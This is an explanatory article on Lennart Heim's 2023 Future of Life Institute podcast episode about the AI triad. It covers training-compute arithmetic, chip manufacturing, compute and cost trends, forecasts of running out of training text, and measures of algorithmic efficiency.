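# Lennart Heim on the AI triad: the 2023 Future of Life Institute Podcast episode on compute, data and algorithms

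## The 2023 episode and the idea of the AI triad

The AI triad divides the inputs to machine learning into computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and nearly every prominent AI system of the past decade uses it. Forecasters use the triad because they can track the growth of these inputs but can't measure the abilities of a system that does not exist yet.

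Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), discussed this kind of forecasting in the Future of Life Institute's *Lennart Heim on the AI Triad* (2023), a podcast episode of 30 March 2023. The institute is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Gus Docker, the Future of Life Institute's podcast host and director, asked the questions. The stated purpose was to discuss how research on AI hardware can help to forecast AI progress. The Future of Life Institute released the conversation at a length of 48 minutes, with seven chapters after a minute of introduction:

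| Chapter | Starts at | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI triad | 1:00 | 5 min 26 s |
| Modern chip production | 6:26 | 9 min 28 s |
| Forecasting AI with compute | 15:54 | 11 min 24 s |
| Running out of data? | 27:18 | 5 min 19 s |
| Three eras of AI training | 32:37 | 5 min 21 s |
| Next chip paradigm | 37:58 | 6 min 23 s |
| AI takeoff speeds | 44:21 | about 4 min |

Chips and compute take up four of the chapters and about 33 of the 48 minutes. Data gets five minutes, and no chapter title mentions algorithms. A week later, the Future of Life Institute released a companion episode, *Lennart Heim on Compute Governance* (2023), on options for governing the compute that AI labs use.

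The account below of Heim's views on these subjects is based on his papers and on interviews with transcripts. The two main interviews are *AI Compute 101*, which Jordan Schneider co-hosted on the ChinaTalk podcast in early 2023 with Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, and *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published that June.

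Heim came to AI policy from electrical engineering. He studied at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich and worked on fitting machine learning onto small devices. He entered the field with a four-part series, *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021), which he wrote partly to find out whether the topic suited him. He warned readers there that he trusted his judgment on hardware engineering more than his reading of what hardware trends mean for AI progress, which the kind of forecast discussed in the episode depends on. He went on to co-found Epoch (now Epoch AI), a group that collects data on trends in AI, and to join GovAI. Later he led the compute team at RAND, a large US think tank, and taught policy analysis at its graduate school. GovAI's profile *Lennart Heim* still lists him there, but by May 2026 he had left RAND and was working independently on semiconductors and AI policy.

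### From a list of inputs to a production function

The name "AI triad" comes from Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Buchanan summarized the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He contrasted this with earlier expert systems, in which programmers encoded human knowledge for a computer to process. His example was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using a good deal of knowledge that grandmasters had supplied in advance.

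Buchanan was writing for policymakers. He thought officials who did not understand AI would become a passive audience to the people building it, slow to see what it could do for the causes they cared about and unaware of what it could not yet do. He wanted them to know the three components well enough to avoid both mistakes, and to treat flaws such as opacity and hidden bias as problems that call for policy as well as engineering.

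Heim did not claim to have invented the division into compute, data and algorithms, which computer scientists had long used. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez usually cited as *AI and Compute*, opens with nearly the same list. Amodei and Hernandez concentrated on compute because it is easy to count, while algorithmic innovation and data are difficult to track. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) also name compute, data and algorithmic advances as the fundamental factors, then study compute because they could quantify it most readily. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) used the same list when they wrote about compute as a tool of government.

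Heim likes a different name for the idea, the "AI production function". Economists use the term for the relation between what goes into a process, such as labour and machinery, and how much comes out. For AI it would read

capability = f(compute, data, algorithms).

Describing AI capability as a function of compute, data and algorithms, rather than just listing them, raises two further questions: how much does capability improve with more of each input, and can more of one make up for a shortage of another?

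Heim did not commit to a view on the relative weight of the inputs. He told Schneider that the debate "has not settled on this one yet" and that the answer depends on whom you ask. He was firm only that compute is necessary, since nobody can do AI without processors, and that somebody should therefore study it even if it makes up just a third of the function. That is a good reason not to ignore compute, but it does not show that compute matters more than data or algorithms, because a learning system needs those too. Heim acknowledged the need for algorithms later in the same conversation, when he said that making a model ten million times bigger is not enough because "you still need an algorithm".

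There are stronger arguments for putting compute first, and Heim went through several of them in *Transformative AI and Compute*. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers who build human knowledge into their programs gain in the short run but lose in the long run to general methods that use more computation. On this view, a new algorithm matters mostly to the extent that it lets people use more compute. The essayist Gwern Branwen described a bolder version, the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger copies of it. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which Matthew Barnett wrote in 2023, rates compute above data as an explanation of progress and adds that compute may drive much of the progress in algorithms too. Heim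 was more cautious in 2021, calling the relative importance of the factors unclear, but he reported what seemed to him a consensus among experts that compute had mattered at least as much as either of the others over the previous decade.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Measuring the inputs requires a few definitions. A model's *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion. *Training* adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on examples. *Inference* is the use of the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Language models read text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. A *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication.

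FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The abbreviations look almost identical, and Heim told Wiblin and Harris that he had been fighting with newspapers over them. In his 2021 series, he compared a number of operations to a distance that takes more or less time to travel depending on the vehicle.

*Training compute* normally means the FLOP used in the final training run. It leaves out inference and the trial runs in which developers test designs and settings, so the total compute used to develop a system can be a good deal higher. Using a model once takes far less compute than training it, but the uses add up. *Transformative AI and Compute Reading list*, by Heim, collects companies' estimates from 2021 and 2022 of the share of their machine learning compute that went to inference, ranging from 60% at Google to about 90% at Amazon's cloud business.

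Developers often do not report their training compute, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide explains that the group's database has to fill many gaps by calculation. In January 2022 Sevilla, Heim and colleagues summarised how to do it. When a model reads a token, numbers pass along the connections of its network. In a language model there is roughly one connection per parameter, and each takes one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass, and inference needs nothing else. In training a backward pass follows, in which the computer works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and it takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so another 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token:

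training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 300 million quadrillion operations, far more than the "quadrillions of calculations" Buchanan wrote of in the CSET paper, where GPT-3 was his main example.

The factor of 6 is an approximation. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the ratio of backward to forward operations can range from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the type of layer and how many examples the computer processes at once. This variation hardly matters when comparing amounts of training compute that span many powers of ten.

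The rule shows how closely the inputs depend on one another. To train GPT-3 on twice as much text, OpenAI would have had to double the compute or halve the size of the model. The same 3 × 10^23 FLOP could have trained a model of 87.5 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Whether that model would have been better than GPT-3 depends on how well the algorithm learns from more text and from more parameters, which the rule doesn't measure.

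One can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming a share of 30% for large language models. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^14 FLOP per second. At 30%, they deliver a total of 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, and a run the size of GPT-3's takes about 12 days. Hardware research is useful to forecasters because someone who can predict the number, speed and price of chips can predict how large a training run companies will be able to afford, and from there how big a model they could train on how much text. Predicting what the model can do from the size of the run takes separate evidence.

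The two methods give similar results when both can be used. OpenAI tried them on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. Its developers trained it on two graphics cards for five to six days, which works out at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting operations gave a figure about 6% lower. Training GPT-3 took more than 600,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

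Neither method measures how good the algorithm is, though, and an example in the appendix to the same analysis shows how much that can leave out. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, first appeared in a 2017 paper. OpenAI estimated that the paper's training run used the equivalent of about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one forty-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, so a ranking by compute would make it look like a minor experiment. Someone on Sutton's side would reply that the transformer mattered because it could use so much more compute, and that seems right too. Algorithms and compute seem to multiply each other's effects, so it makes little sense to ask which of them GPT-3 owed more to.

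One can sensibly ask how much a little more of one input would add while the others stay the same. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), addresses this question and argues that compute has been important "on every margin discovered so far". It was a reply to John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who had argued after the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 that scarcity fosters innovation. Heim had called the debate unsettled in early 2023, and it was still going two years later.

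### Talent, money, energy and feedback from users

The triad leaves out several things that matter to AI, most obviously talent. CSET, which published Buchanan's paper, describes the foundations of AI on its reports page as "talent, data and computational power", with talent in place of algorithms. When Miller asked what goes into better algorithms, Heim said one could "naively" answer talent. But he thought it also depends on how hard people are pushed, since programmers could be wasteful while chips kept getting faster.

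But talent does not belong only under algorithms, because engineers design the chips and people choose and clean the data. Heim also told Schneider that running one training job across thousands of chips is a separate academic discipline, and that teams neglecting it can spend $10 million on work that could have cost $1 million. This kind of skill changes how much useful compute a team gets from its chips.

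Money pays for chips, data and salaries but does not enter the training run itself. In economic terms, it is the budget that limits how much of each input a developer can have. Schneider said that the triad applies to a single product and also, "one level of abstraction up", to a national system of innovation. Compute, data and algorithms are close to a full list of inputs for a single training run, but a company or country needs talent and money to obtain them.

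Energy fits most easily under compute, as a cost of running the chips. Heim explained to Wiblin and Harris that data centre operators want chips with small transistors, even though they have plenty of floor space, because small transistors use less electricity, which is a large part of the cost. Treating energy as part of compute works well enough for counting FLOP, but it can mislead forecasters. A company with a warehouse full of chips and no grid connection has no usable compute, and a forecaster who looked only at chip sales would not notice.

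User feedback fits the triad worst. A stored rating or corrected answer is data, but it exists only because people used an earlier model, which took inference compute, and because that model was good enough for them to bother. OpenAI had already broadened the category of data in 2018 to include "interactive environments". The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, so its developers were in effect turning compute into data.

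Developers can also keep improving a model after the expensive training run ends. Heim's reading list includes a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. Heim writes that fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, can improve performance on certain benchmarks by up to 20 times using less than 1% of the final run's compute. All of this can still be classified under compute, data or algorithms, but a production function for a single run has no term for what a developer learned from the previous model and its users.

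## Compute: chips, training trends and cost

Compute comes from physical chips, and very few companies can make the best ones.

### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, the American company that receives most of the money spent on AI chips, designs its chips but has no factories to make them. Its engineers decide how the circuits will multiply, add and move numbers, then send the design to a manufacturer. Heim told Wiblin and Harris that this split between designers and manufacturers emerged over the past few decades. Apple works the same way, while Intel has handled every step itself.

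The manufacturer projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, or wafer, and builds up the transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, layer by layer. Printing the smallest transistors takes extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Japanese firms tried to build their own and, by Heim's account, wasted billions. ASML's most important buyer is TSMC in Taiwan, which Heim said in 2023 had about 90% of the market for cutting-edge chips.

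The next step is packaging, in which workers and machines cut a wafer into its many chips and mount them together with memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. Heim covered packaging only briefly in 2023, but packaging capacity has since become one of the scarcest parts of chip production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. A forecast based only on ASML's machines and TSMC's wafers would therefore have been too high. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

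Finally, an operator puts thousands of chips into a data centre, with the cables, cooling and electricity to run them as one system. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws as much power as about a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Building one takes about two years. The largest known is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch AI uses as a unit.

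### Why specialised chips beat general ones

The central processor (CPU) in a laptop can run any program, but it does only a few things at a time. A graphics processor (GPU) has many simpler units that do the same operation at once. Nvidia and others developed GPUs to draw video game graphics, which takes a lot of matrix multiplication (multiplying rows of numbers by columns and adding up the results). Training a neural network is also mostly matrix multiplication. Each entry in the resulting table is independent of the others, so the GPU can calculate them in parallel.

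Heim told Schneider that this made GPUs 10 to 100 times more efficient than CPUs for AI, without smaller transistors. Chip designers made a further gain by lowering numerical precision, since neural networks tolerate rough numbers and a chip can process an 8-bit number faster than a 64-bit one.

A chip built for a single application is even more specialised. In *Transformative AI and Compute* Heim gave the example of Bitcoin mining, where the calculation never changes and nobody can compete without dedicated hardware. AI has no single fixed calculation, so he was unsure whether its chips would become that specialised. But he expected AI to be in what the researchers Thompson and Spanuth call the "fast lane", the group of applications with enough demand to justify the cost of their own chips. Other applications rely on general processors, which improve more slowly.

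Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which it designed for neural networks, is the main test of how much further specialisation can go. In figures published by Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as many operations per dollar in late 2025 as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI priced Google's chip at what Google pays to have it made and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared Google's newer Ironwood chip with Nvidia's at the costs an outside buyer would face. At one typical speed, Ironwood generated text for 19% less than Nvidia's B200 and 34% less than its B300. The two comparisons cover different chips and tasks, but it seems likely that much of the 2.5-fold gap comes from Nvidia's margin rather than Google's engineering.

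Wiblin pointed out that designers can move from general to specialised chips only once. Heim had similarly told Schneider that new chip architectures, like smaller transistors, are getting harder to find.

### Three eras, or perhaps two

Sevilla and colleagues measured how fast training compute has grown by collecting 123 milestone machine learning systems published since 1952. They estimated the compute for each either from the number of operations or from the hardware. Heim thought such estimates good enough for trends over several years, provided they were right to within a factor of ten. Steady doubling makes a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and the team fitted three of them:

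| Systems | Number | Doubling time | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | about 20 months | 17 to 29 months |
| Regular scale, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | about 6 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Very large, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | about 10 months | 8 to 17 months |

The early rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The change around 2010 is solid, because the result is hardly different if the second era begins in 2010 or 2012.

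The third era begins with AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, and covers systems that took 10 to 100 times more compute than the trend for other systems. Treating them separately helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used so much more compute than other systems that a single trend fitted to all of them rises steeply up to that point and then goes nearly flat. GPT-3, three years later, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

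Still, Sevilla and colleagues were not confident in the distinction. They chose the very large systems by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fit the choice. There were few of these systems, so their slower growth could be noise. When the team fitted a single trend to all 98 systems since 2010, the doubling time was 5.6 months. Training compute for the record-setting models, taken separately, grew as fast after September 2015 as before.

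The two trend lines also can't both continue. By the paper's fits, the gap between very large and regular systems shrank from about 1,300-fold in 2016 to about 30-fold in 2022. At that rate, regular systems would catch up before 2030, and very large systems would no longer be a separate class.

Later data support this. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Doubling every ten months would give only 2.3-fold growth a year. The third era now looks like a one-time jump in budgets at a few rich companies, followed by growth at about the old rate.

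### A millionfold in ten years

Doubling every six months for ten years gives 20 doublings, an increase of about a million-fold (2^20). Moore's law gives five doublings in the same time, a 32-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 33,000 has to come from better designs, more chips, longer training runs and the money to pay for them.

Heim warned in 2021 against attributing all the remaining growth to spending, because Moore's law misses the gain from moving to GPUs. That is a fair point about the early 2010s, but better hardware explains only a small part of the growth since then. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys 37 times more performance. That figure already includes better designs as well as smaller transistors.

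Developers covered most of the rest by spending more. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the trend line for the hardware cost of a milestone system's final training run rises from two cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. This matters for forecasting because budgets can grow much faster than chip technology improves for a while, but not indefinitely.

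### Forecasting from compute

The forecasting method Heim studied in 2021 comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra. She wanted to know when someone might build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method is to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which somebody could afford that much.

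The second step multiplies three quantities:

affordable effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × gain in algorithmic efficiency.

*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which get the same result from fewer operations. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country and assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit.

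The first step of Cotra's model, the estimate of how much compute a transformative system needs, is weaker than her hardware forecast, though she considered the forecast probably the least informed piece. Anyone can compare a hardware forecast with new chips as they come out. Epoch AI's figures since 2023 show performance per dollar doubling every 1.7 years, somewhat faster than Cotra assumed. Her estimates of the compute required relied on comparisons with biology, such as the computation done by a human brain, and nobody can check them before the system exists. Past systems are only a partial guide because, as Epoch AI cautioned in its 2023 cost study, doubling the compute has not always produced the same improvement.

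The effect of an error in the first step depends on the second. If the true compute requirement is 1,000 times higher than the estimate, the delay is a little over four years while training compute grows fivefold a year. If spending stops growing and only hardware improves, at 49% a year, the delay is 17 years. Both figures leave out better algorithms, which would shorten the delays. So a forecaster needs to know how long budgets can keep rising.

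### When the money runs out

Heim estimated for Schneider that training PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, cost roughly $9 million to $14 million. The estimate covers only the final training run. Google used 6,144 TPUs for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336 hours, according to a passage Heim quoted from the PaLM paper. That totals 8.4 million chip-hours, which puts his estimate at $1.07 to $1.67 per chip-hour.

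If these trends continue, six-month doublings will multiply compute by 4 each year, and two-year doublings will multiply price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, by about 1.4. Spending must then grow by 4 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.8-fold a year. One percent of US GDP was about $233 billion in 2021, some 17,000 to 26,000 times the cost of PaLM. At 2.8-fold growth a year, the cost of a single training run would reach that amount in nine to ten years, around 2031 or 2032, and the entire US GDP a little over four years later. This fits Heim's warning, reported in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024), that this could in theory happen around the mid-2030s.

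Heim did not expect anybody to pay that, and told Meyer that for 1% of GDP "the capabilities need to be quite good". His extrapolation was meant to show that the trend has to break, and roughly when. Epoch AI's 2023 study also reached 2032 by simple extrapolation, but its author's best guess was 2040, assuming cost growth would slow to about 1.6-fold a year.

It has not slowed that much. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the growth in the cost of the most compute-intensive models at 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's latest figures for language models are higher again, and all three are above the rates in the extrapolation from PaLM:

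| Growth per year | Extrapolation from PaLM | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 4× | 5× |
| Performance per dollar | 1.4× | 1.49× |
| Cost of a training run | 2.8× | 3.5× |

The level of spending is harder to estimate. Extending the trend line from PaLM to July 2026 gives a training run costing between $750 million and $1.2 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data and puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That looks a little below the trend, but Heim used cloud prices, which include the provider's profit, while Poleg's chart spreads the purchase price of the chips over their working life. The estimates behind the chart are also very uncertain because companies disclose so little about their leading models.

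If the most expensive training run costs $500 million today and costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost will reach 1% of US GDP, now about $300 billion, in about five years, which again gives 2031.

The supply of chips will probably slow the trend before then. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, only half as fast as the compute in the largest training runs, so those runs' share of the supply doubles every year. Their share can keep rising for now because, as Epoch AI points out, the top labs still use only part of the world's AI compute. Once the labs use most of it, their training runs can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Making the supply grow faster would be very expensive, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

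Electricity also limits the size of training runs. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the data centre campuses then under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year from there, it would reach 7 × 10^29 FLOP by the start of 2030. That is more than any one of those campuses could support, though several linked together might be enough.

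The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts the financial limit at about 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Some companies may well earn enough revenue to meet that condition. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost it almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### After smaller transistors

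Heim told Wiblin and Harris that Moore's law in its literal sense "will definitely stop", because each reduction in transistor size costs exponentially more. He cared more about computing performance, which engineers can raise in other ways, such as stacking circuits or doing calculations inside the memory.

His 2021 series lists three sources of further progress, plus "unknown unknowns". Engineers can keep improving today's silicon chips. If that progress slows, manufacturers can produce each design for longer and spread its development costs over more units, which makes chips cheaper even if they don't get faster. Cotra's forecast of a 144-fold gain in about 20 years combined an 18-fold gain from better chips with an 8-fold gain from cheaper production. The third possibility is a different kind of hardware, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Heim named optical, neuromorphic and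 quantum computing as candidates. He expected the field to switch once one of them became cheaper and more efficient than silicon, but he did not predict which or when.

An optical chip calculates with light. Engineers encode numbers in beams and send the beams through components that shift the light waves, so that the light coming out carries the result of a matrix multiplication. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* traces the current interest in these chips to a 2017 neural network on an optical chip from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

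Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, with many artificial neurons as their basic processing units. According to SPIE's *The rise of brain-like computers and the role of photonics*, Intel's version was 16 times as energy-efficient as conventional chips on selected deep learning tasks. That would save a data centre a lot of energy, but it doesn't show that the chips can train a large language model. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* describes both optical and neuromorphic computing as years from broad commercial impact. Quantum computers, which use the behaviour of matter at very small scales, suit certain problems, and no leading AI company trains its language models on them.

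Large numbers of more specialised chips have reached AI data centres. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their combined computing power at the equivalent of 2 million H100s, double the previous quarter's. Google now sells TPUs to other companies as well as renting them out.

Nvidia moved in the same direction in 2026, when it added technology from the chip company Groq to its Vera Rubin system as a coprocessor to ease the shortage of memory bandwidth. In *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, Peddie sees this as a short-term fix. He expects limits on electricity to eventually make optical and neuromorphic chips economically necessary, though neither displaces Nvidia today.

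These changes make it harder to forecast from FLOP alone. Heim warned in 2021 that FLOP per dollar measures a computer's logic but not its memory or the connections between chips. Epoch AI has since developed an index that includes them. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

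## Data and algorithmic efficiency

Until 2022 most developers used their compute to train large models on relatively little text. That year Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had trained its earlier model, Gopher, with about the same compute but four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test.

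GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the Chinchilla rule, OpenAI would have got a better model from the same compute with about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

Heim gave a higher figure for data when he spoke to Schneider, saying that a model 100 times bigger needs 500 times the data. That would take 100 × 500 = 50,000 times the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model needs 100 times the data and so 10,000 times the compute. A 2020 OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan implied only about 30 times the data. Heim's figure makes more sense if the starting model was trained on too little text, as GPT-3 was. A GPT-3 with 100 times the parameters would need 350 trillion tokens to reach 20 per parameter, almost 1,200 times what OpenAI used. But Heim gave no derivation, and 500 does not hold as a general rule.

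### How much text there is

Miller doubted that anyone could run out of data when the world has so much of it. Heim answered that high-quality text would run short first because there are only so many books. To show why quality matters, he said that a child who learned only from the message board 4chan would reason badly.

He added that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. He had not read ten million books, but he could sometimes reason as well as ChatGPT, and an image system might need to see a cat 10,000 times to recognise one. Someone who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 660 million words in 60 years, and GPT-3's training text was more than 300 times as long. A data shortage is therefore partly due to current algorithms, and better ones could remove it without any new text.

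Heim had just worked on the question with researchers at Epoch. The first version of their paper, from 2022, compared the amount of text and images on the internet with the growth of training sets. They expected developers to run out of high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060.

In the 2024 revision of the paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, dropped the division into high- and low-quality text, because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections. They estimated the stock in three steps:

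- Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each and 4 bytes to a token. That makes about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the team arrived at a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
- Between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on.
- Developers can train on the good part several times. Each pass helps less than the one before, and the team treated repetition as equivalent to having three to five times as much text.

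This left an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The team's median date for exhaustion was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The team now expected good text to last a few years longer than it had thought in 2022, and the web as a whole to run out sooner.

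The Chinchilla rule gives the size of the training run that would use everything up. If tokens are 20 times parameters, then

tokens = √(20/6 × training compute),

so 400 trillion tokens go with about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often make it smaller and train it on more text than the rule recommends. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that doing this fivefold would bring the shortage forward by a year.

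Other sources of human data would not help for long. Private messages and closed social media platforms could raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but that would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using them would seriously violate people's privacy. The team estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, too little to prevent a shortage. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

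### Whether a shortage has slowed progress

The supply of text probably has not limited the largest training runs so far. A developer who used all of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train on text at 20 tokens per parameter would need about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the estimated stock. If compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028 and, at the same ratio, need roughly the whole stock, in line with the 2024 forecast. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov projects a fourfold shortage of training data for a leading model in 2028 and a 15-fold shortage in 2031.

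Developers have also had some success with synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for training. Models can produce plenty of it, and OpenAI's were already generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024. But when models are trained repeatedly on such text, their output can become uniform and unrealistic. Villalobos and colleagues judged the evidence mixed in 2024, with the best results in mathematics, programming and games, where a computer can check answers.

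Reinforcement learning uses the same advantage. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those a checker accepts. Developers do this after *pretraining*, when the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, by then chief science officer of Anthropic, replied with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A Chinese account of the exchange, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), sets the losses beside scores on Anthropic's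 version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, so nearly all of the 22-point difference between them came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than any of the others but scored below o1. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, had the same loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

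That flat stretch is what one would expect if the labs had run out of good text, but the losses then fell quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the AI testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still works.

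A less dramatic explanation for the acceleration, from LessWrong commenter gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. This seems plausible, and it would mean that an engineering failure, not a shortage of text, caused the slow period. OpenAI measured the losses on its own computer code, so they are weak evidence about how much good prose is left.

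Either way, progress in capabilities did not slow down when pretraining did. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came around the time labs turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Difficulty with pretraining may have pushed labs towards reinforcement learning, but if so, the switch did little to hold back progress.

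### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much training compute methods from different years need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image classification in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

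Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied a wider set of image systems in 2022 and estimated that the compute requirement halved every nine months, with a range of four to 25 months. They found that better algorithms had contributed about as much as more compute, and Heim mentioned this to Schneider as a corrective to people who had always said that scaling is all you need. For language, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute requirement had halved about every eight months since 2012.

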